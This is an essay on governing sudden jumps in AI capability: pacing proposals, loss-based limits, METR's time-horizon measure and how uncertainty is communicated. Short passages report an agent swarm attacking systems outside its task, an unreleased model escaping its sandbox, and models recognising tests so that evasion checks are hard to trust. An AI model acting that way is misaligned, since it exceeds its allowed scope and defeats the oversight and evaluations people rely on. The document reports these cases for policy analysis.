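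Clayton cited the accord on 5 December when he called on AI companies to act responsibly with their encryption findings. The White House had set deadlines for carrying it out on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are due to hire auditors before the standards for the audits are set.

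## Agreeing the response before the jump

American officials had days or weeks to decide what to do about Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, with little public evidence. An alternative is to agree in advance on a *trigger*, a measured level of capability at which a company or government must act, and on what the action will be. People can then debate the drawbacks of the action before anyone is alarmed. But they have to choose the level without knowing exactly what a model that reaches it will be able to do.

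The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments, calls the underlying problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI can gain abilities faster than researchers can study their risks. A government can act early on weak evidence and risk imposing a needless measure, or wait for strong evidence and risk acting too late for the measure to work.

### How likely the harm has to be

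A simple rule gives the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile:

act if probability of harm > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the probability threshold for acting is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At that probability, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as the cost of acting. So it can be right to act against something that will probably never happen. A government that always acted at 5% would seem in hindsight to have overreacted 19 times out of 20.

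The rule assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%, and if it prevents a quarter, the threshold rises to 20%. The export controls of June 2026 did nothing to stop an American criminal from using a jailbreak, so justifying them would require a higher probability of harm than justifying a measure that fixed the jailbreak itself.

The rule also assumes that people can measure the cost and the loss in the same units and must decide now. In practice, they can often wait. Suppose the probability of harm is 8%, acting now costs 1, and never acting has an expected cost of 1.6. A government could also wait until it knows whether the harm is coming, and pay for the action only if it is.

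| Share of the loss that late action prevents | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 1.28 |

Waiting is better than acting now as long as late action still prevents more than about 43% of the loss. Much of the case for triggers is that they can raise this share. A company that has already built and tested its safeguards can switch them on quickly, while one that starts from nothing may need months.

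### Thresholds, if-then commitments and pacing

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described a general form for such promises. If a model gains a particular dangerous ability, its developer delays the model until particular safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would first have to be able to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever arrive can still agree on this, because a sceptic expects the promise to place little burden on the developer.

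Anthropic published a framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each framework defines *capability thresholds* for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the safeguards that go with each threshold.

Governments have more often used computing power as the trigger, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It used to be a reasonable guide. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the computing power used in training, and adding more reliably produced stronger models. Developers have since made large gains by other methods that the rules often fail to count. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned early that much planned legislation relied on the older pattern.

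The warning looks right. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models.

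In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies went further and proposed limiting the pace of progress itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for this because AI's growing role in building new AI had sped up progress since the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, which in terms of the decision rule means that the same action had become much more effective.

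Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. By November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He now wanted a law that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether.

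Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal a few hours after the second essay. They wanted to cap how far AI could exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as confidence in safety grew. Companies would also have to show at each capability threshold that their safeguards were good enough. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) notes that they gave few details and did not mention a role for government.

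Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit agreed while one company is ahead could preserve its lead, although Amodei did ask for legislation that would bind Anthropic too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but does not really argue for it. If Amodei is wrong, slowing down somewhat may prevent much less of the loss than he expects.

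### A common limit on pretraining loss

A speed limit needs a metric, and in November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and Pachocki thinks progress on compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

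Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and thinks that current tests may not cover them. The best argument for a limit on loss is that it would also apply to dangers nobody has thought of, unlike a threshold specific to biological weapons. There may be little time to agree on such a limit. At the rate METR fitted for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the range Pachocki describes in five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

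Under his proposal, developers would commit to *common limits*, based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, a practice he expects to become less reliable. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses them. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI employees soon explained that this was not yet a specific proposal.

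Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because it leaves out reinforcement learning, it can be a poor guide to a finished model's ability, as these scores on Anthropic's capability index show:

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
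|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was the more capable model.

A developer could also cheat. According to Kaplan, as reported by 凤凰网, a company could change its training so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Loss has been an informative metric partly because nobody had a reason to make it look bad, and a binding limit would give every company a reason to do so. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other metrics are even easier to distort.

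Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit applied only to pretraining. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it is an average per token and Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer makes 1,000 tokens and the other 1,250, the models score 0.90 and 0.72, and the second looks much closer to the limit. A fairly easy solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.225 for both. Companies would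 also have to use the same text, ideally one that outsiders could check.

Research that continues under a limit is harder to deal with. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies would keep finding better algorithms while they waited, and that a country that stole the results would probably end the arrangement suddenly. So a limit could itself cause a jump. gw explained the steep fall in OpenAI's loss as two years of delayed research taking effect over a few training runs, which shows how that might happen. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

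Kaplan proposed tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggested combining these measures with another of Amodei's ideas, that companies should wait before using a powerful new model to develop stronger ones. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's list at least partly addresses this complaint.

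Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki had asked for "perplexity and other measurements" from the start. Kaplan's additions also have problems. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes an evasion test hard to trust. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research relied heavily on evidence the public can't see. Using several measures makes a limit harder to get around but also produces more false alarms.

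### Jump, rate or level

Loss and capability scores both measure a level, but a trigger could depend on the rate of progress or the size of a jump. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, took up this question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* when critics said he had been too alarmist about Mythos Preview. He put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at about 50%, but argued that the right response depends on a model's absolute ability and the trend, not on its lead over other models.

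Mythos Preview may only have drawn attention to an ability to find security flaws that AI models were already gaining, but people would still need to defend themselves against it. The number of security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and the browser's users had no reason to care how many of those were due to one model. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, Mythos was a smaller jump than it seemed, but the danger was greater because the ability was spreading faster.

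This seems right about what makes a model dangerous, but a model's level of capability can be hard to establish. Wiblin himself withdrew an earlier statement that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, because finding serious flaws in every major system doesn't prove that a model can combine them into a complete attack.

The case for paying attention to jumps is that they leave less time to prepare. If progress is steady,

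time left = (dangerous level − current level) ÷ rate of progress

Suppose that a metric stands at 150, that models become dangerous at 160, and that safeguards take six months to build.

| | Current level | Points a year | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 150 | 14 | 8.6 months |
| Progress twice as fast | 150 | 28 | 4.3 months |
| After a jump worth seven months | 158.2 | 14 | 1.6 months |

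The safeguards are ready in time when progress is steady. They are late in the other two cases, and the jump leaves the least time even though the rate hasn't changed.

A jump can also show that forecasts were wrong. Progress on the MATH benchmark, for example, took one year when forecasters had expected it to take four. After an error like that, forecasters' estimates of when the next dangerous ability will arrive deserve less trust, and it makes sense to prepare earlier. Wiblin's view partly allows for this, since he considers the trend in capability as well as its level.

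The size of a jump is a poor trigger for action by itself. A large jump at a harmless level doesn't require an emergency response, and steady progress can reach a dangerous level without any jump. Jumps are also easy to dispute. Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview had an interval from 3 to 13 months, so people would have argued over whether a rule requiring action after a six-month jump applied. Estimates of a capability level are uncertain too, but they don't depend on which trend line someone chooses.

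The most sensible design is probably a trigger based on level, set low enough to allow for both ordinary progress and a possible jump. In the example, six months of ordinary progress is 7 points, and a jump worth seven months adds about 8. The trigger should therefore be set at about 145, and the company should already have started building safeguards. The drawback is that if no jump comes, the safeguards will be ready about seven months before anyone needs them.

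### When a model reaches the line

The clearest case of a company honouring a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed it, but could no longer rule that out. The company tightened its security and blocked more answers about such weapons. Keeping this promise required fairly little sacrifice, because Anthropic could still sell the model.

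A promise to stop demands more of a company, and companies have weakened theirs. Anthropic originally promised not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when Kaplan told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes make the commitments depend on what competitors do, which helps explain why the proposals of autumn 2026 emphasized common limits so strongly.

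Companies slowed down several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has also disclosed that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. This pause may have been part of the same slowdown. 凤凰网 reports that the September pause followed a series of safety incidents, and that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks for reasons unrelated to an accident.

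These pauses are evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. But OpenAI was reacting to incidents, and neither company is reported to have stopped because a metric had passed an agreed limit, so we can learn little from the pauses about whether a company would obey such a limit when it was about to overtake a rival. In September Altman talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement might be difficult. Each company would need to know that the others had stopped. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to check this, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

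## Showing an uncertain jump in numbers, words and charts

Anyone who measures a model against a trigger also has to report how close the model came and how uncertain the measurement is. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview could be written as "seven months ahead of the trend", "three to thirteen months ahead" or "probably well ahead". All three describe the same result, but readers will learn different things from each.

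### Ranges and hedges

Officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make people distrust the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested this. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some texts gave a single figure, some added a numerical range, and others added a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

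Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or in words. Their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. One experiment used an article on the BBC News website, so the finding doesn't rest only on paid survey participants. A plausible explanation is that readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but have to guess when they get only a vague remark.

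Stating uncertainty as a number can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants decide whether to treat roads against ice. People who saw the probability of freezing as well as the expected temperature made better decisions, and they lost less trust when a forecast turned out wrong. But both studies concern things most people understand, unemployment and freezing. Most people don't know what a capability score of 150 means, so a range around it may help them less.

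### What "likely" means to a reader

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, told a State Department official that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

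Kent proposed fixed probabilities for words, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar scale, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%.

Readers don't always interpret probability phrases according to a published scale. David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to volunteers, first in the United States and then, for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), in 24 countries. The volunteers generally understood the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentences gave the numbers alongside the words.

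Readers interpret probability phrases much more accurately when the numbers appear beside them. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested how 924 people interpreted the scale of phrases that American intelligence agencies now use. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when readers had no guide to the scale, and 66% did when the numerical range followed each phrase in brackets. A table that readers could open in another window did not help substantially. This fits the missile gap, when the caution about 500 Soviet missiles was in a footnote and most readers never learned of it.

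### Bands, cones and two different outcomes

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as *fan charts* since 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the latest figure, darkest in the middle, and the whole fan is meant to contain the result about nine times out of ten. The US National Hurricane Center's *cone of uncertainty* looks similar, but traditionally the centre of the storm should stay inside it only about two-thirds of the time.

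Many people misread the cone. Broad and colleagues (2007) studied the 2004 hurricane season in *Misinterpretations of the "cone of uncertainty" in Florida*. During Hurricane Charley, some residents focused on the centre line, which pointed towards Tampa, and thought they were safe because they lived to one side of it. The storm came ashore well south of Tampa but inside the cone. In later laboratory experiments, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw a cone tended to think the storm would grow, because the cone got wider. A chart of many possible paths reduced this error but caused another, because people expected more damage at a place if a line happened to cross it.

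An AI forecast that allows for a jump is also harder to show, because its outcomes form two separate groups. In the earlier mixture forecast, a metric had a 90% chance of staying on its trend, at around 115, and a 10% chance of jumping to around 145. A single band covering the middle 90% of outcomes would run from 109 to 145, including the unlikely values between the two groups.

The result has less than a 2% chance of landing within three points of 127, the centre of that band, compared with a 49% chance of landing within three points of 115. Someone who reads the band as the Floridians read the cone would still expect a result near 127. The top of the band also falls in the middle of the jump scenario, so a jump of average size would lie at the edge and look barely possible. Shading the band darkest in the middle doesn't solve this.

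It is clearer to show the two scenarios separately:

| Scenario | Odds | Likely result if it happens (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| The past trend continues | 9 in 10 | 108 to 122 |
| The metric jumps | 1 in 10 | 129 to 161 |

On a chart, these would be two narrower bands, each labelled with its odds. Without the labels, two bands of similar size would look equally likely. The forecaster also has to state the chance of a jump, which readers can then dispute. This format suits only forecasts whose outcomes fall into distinct groups. If a jump could be of any size, two bands would suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has.

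### The choice of axis

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis but equal multiples on a *logarithmic* axis. The distance from 1 to 2 on a logarithmic axis is therefore the same as from 10 to 20, and steady doubling appears as a straight line.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues compared linear and logarithmic charts of American COVID-19 deaths. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of people shown the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. The two groups also differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. The effect on opinion is less certain than the effect on understanding, because a Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues the same year found that the choice of scale made no difference to support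 for confinement measures.

These results favour linear axes for showing how much something has changed, but linear axes are worse for showing whether a doubling process has jumped. On a linear axis that ends at the latest value, the most recent doubling always fills the top half of the chart. Progress therefore seems to have just taken off, whether the chart dates from 2020 or 2026. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling forms a straight line, and a real jump appears as a point above it.

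A jump can look very small on a logarithmic chart. The longest AI time horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026, or roughly 14 doublings. On a logarithmic chart of that period, a jump that doubled the record would take up about one-fourteenth of the height. People who can't read a logarithmic axis miss large changes, but a linear axis exaggerates ordinary growth for people who don't expect exponentials, so a careful chart-maker might print both versions.

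### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the measure behind what may be the best-known chart in AI. The measure's history shows how these problems arise in public.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

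chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives 1 ÷ 2 when the task length equals h. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. Suppose two models both have an h of 4 hours, but one has a slope of 1 and the other 0.5.

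| Task length for a human | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Both models have a 50% horizon of 4 hours. At 80% success, the first has a horizon of 1 hour and the second only 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β), so a shallow slope makes it much shorter. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

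Models do become less reliable as tasks get longer, but the formula exaggerates the gap. It assumes that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. But its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done strictly better.

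### Doubling times and a changed set of tasks

METR added more long tasks and removed or repaired faulty ones in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the time it took the horizon to double, measured with both sets:

| Models included | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

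Progress since 2024 has therefore been about twice as fast as the long-run average in either column. (The long-run figure in the second column uses the old results for models before 2023.) But the new tasks also made recent progress look faster even for the same models. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

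A reader who compared a 2025 headline with one from 2026 could mistake part of this revision for an acceleration in AI progress.

### From 5 hours to 66

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differ because METR corrected its result. In February 2026 METR put the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it fixed a mistake in its statistical method. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

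METR finds these intervals by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws a new random set of tasks from the existing ones, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the horizon depends heavily on a few tasks, the results vary widely.

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but models had improved so much by early 2026 that few such tasks were left. None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. Suppose that the longest tasks in a test take 10 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 1, and about 100 hours with a slope of 0.6. It is hard to tell from the data which slope is right, because the curves differ most at lengths where there are no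 tasks. This is also why the interval is lopsided. For Opus 4.6, it runs from a bit less than half the central estimate to more than five times that estimate.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval, at least for a while. Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on the old set, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The new set had 31 such tasks, and the interval ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within days of that improvement and was already too capable for the new set to measure precisely.

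The interval doesn't include every source of error. METR had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Its researchers' estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the tasks that look longest are the most likely to be overestimated. METR calculated that correcting for such noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but was very unsure. In the other direction, ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthens horizons by 28–47%.

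### The measure in late 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's ability. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, it judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstood detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

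METR published a new version in November with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues state in their title that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is close to the pace since 2024, so a week-long horizon was a record but not a surprise to anyone who had followed the trend.

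The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What the headlines made of it

The Decoder's headline on Opus 4.5 referred to "some tasks lasting nearly five hours". "Some" is a fair qualification, and the article explains the 50% figure and also gives the 80% figure. Faisal's headline a year later is less careful. It mentions that AI still fails a "judgment test", but not that the models fail about half the time on tasks of that length, or that the tasks are mostly about software.

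The technology newsletter Every introduced the Mythos result with the hope of agents that stay on track for hours unsupervised, and described the model as "literally breaking the scale". Both descriptions are misleading. The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI works, and a model can exceed the scale without a sudden leap in capability if the test has too few hard tasks. METR's results for the later and stronger Mythos 5 looked roughly on trend.

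Even the growth rate changed as people repeated it. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the figure was seven months. Four months is close to the revised figure for models since 2023, so readers of either article would have missed that the estimate had changed.

One of the researchers behind the chart tried to correct such errors in a note for METR. He wrote that people overstated the chart's precision, and that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

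He also warned against assuming that people can hand a model any task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

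People can also mistake the scale of hours for a scale of difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because three hours is 5,400 times as long as two seconds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model's time horizon to rise from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement within the lower range could look like a large jump.

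### Critics of the sample and the tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models at the time, so one or two extra successes could considerably raise a model's time horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

METR's own analysis supports the point about small numbers. About 15% of its tasks are public, and removing them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on five machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those five. The METR researcher largely agreed with the broader complaint about training. Companies can train a model on anything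 a computer can grade, so automatically graded tests will tend to overestimate performance in ordinary work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. For the best models of 1 September, Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes.

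This is the most serious criticism, because it concerns the work that people give to AI. But the exact ratios deserve some caution, because Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using ones METR had measured. Some real requests may also be impossible for reasons other than length, such as a missing password. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect assistant could complete only 80%. Naam discusses this objection, and also the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead. A large gap would probably remain after any reasonable correction, since METR itself found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

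In reply to critics, the METR researcher defended the long-run growth rate rather than the individual horizons. Moderate errors in task lengths hardly affect that rate. But he conceded a colleague's point that, because most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times, a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. So the chart is good evidence that progress has been exponential, but weaker evidence about whether it recently sped up.

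### Which choices misled people

Most of the misreadings match a particular feature of the chart:

| Design choice | Misreading it encouraged |
|---|---|
| Hours as the unit of difficulty | AI can work alone for that long |
| The 50% horizon as the main result | AI can reliably finish tasks of that length |
| A general label, "tasks", for mostly software work | AI can do any job of that length |
| One prominent dot per model | Small differences between models are meaningful |
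| A linear axis, in many of the copies that circulate | Progress has only just taken off |
| Dots beyond the longest reliable task | The model has made an extraordinary jump |

These connections are inferences from the wording of articles, because the experiments on chart formats used storms, diseases and economic statistics. METR could easily prevent some of the misreadings by printing "half the time" and "software" beside the hours, and by replacing any dot above the reliable limit with an arrow labelled "at least 16 hours".

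The unit is harder to change. So many people have heard of this chart because it uses hours, whereas a score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means nothing to most readers. But most people already have a firm idea of what it means to work for five hours, so they can draw conclusions without reading the chart's definition.

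## Explaining a sudden gain to people who are not experts

Someone explaining a jump in AI capability to the public usually gets a few sentences, and many readers will see only the headline, so it matters what the explanation includes and what comes first. Nobody seems to have tested a complete message of this kind in an experiment, but past failures suggest eight points to include and a sensible order for them.

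| What to say | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| What the test measured, and who ran it | Readers took METR's time horizon, mostly a measure of software tasks, for the hours an AI can work alone |
| What people who follow the trend had expected | Someone who had ignored AI for 18 months could mistake ordinary progress for a leap |
| How far the result departs from that | Officials agreed that Mythos Preview was an urgent problem, but few could say how large it was |
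| How sure the analysts are | "Could have 500 missiles" turned into "will have 500 missiles" |
| Which other explanations remain | A rise in reported software flaws looked like a leap in AI skill, though more people were also searching |
| What the result means in practice | European regulators knew too little about Mythos Preview to judge the danger to banks |
| What anyone is doing about it | After the encryption warning of December 2026, people had to guess which methods were weak |
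| When there will be more to say | The lower missile figures of 1960 looked like an election-year trick |

Readers need the expected result before the new one, because "seven months ahead" means little to someone who doesn't know there was a trend. The range should appear right beside the estimate, where readers will see it. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that leaves out the range, and the term appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018).

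Readers can also count the same doubt twice. If they read an estimate followed by reasons for caution, they may assume that those reasons weaken the estimate further, even though the analysts have already allowed for them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends saying explicitly that the conclusion takes the uncertainties into account.

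The last two points in the table help people act on what remains unknown. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026), which is about medical decisions, recommends linking each open question to an agreed response, a person responsible for it, and a date or event to prompt a review. Nobody has tested this proposal on AI announcements, but it would have helped in the encryption case.

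### Warnings that come to nothing

Most surprising results won't lead to a disaster, at least not soon, so people may remember some announcements as false alarms. In the small town of Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren repeatedly went off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for the residents, but nobody came.

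Research on hurricanes is more reassuring, suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms make people complacent, and about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time, but adds that agencies can limit the resulting scepticism by being open.

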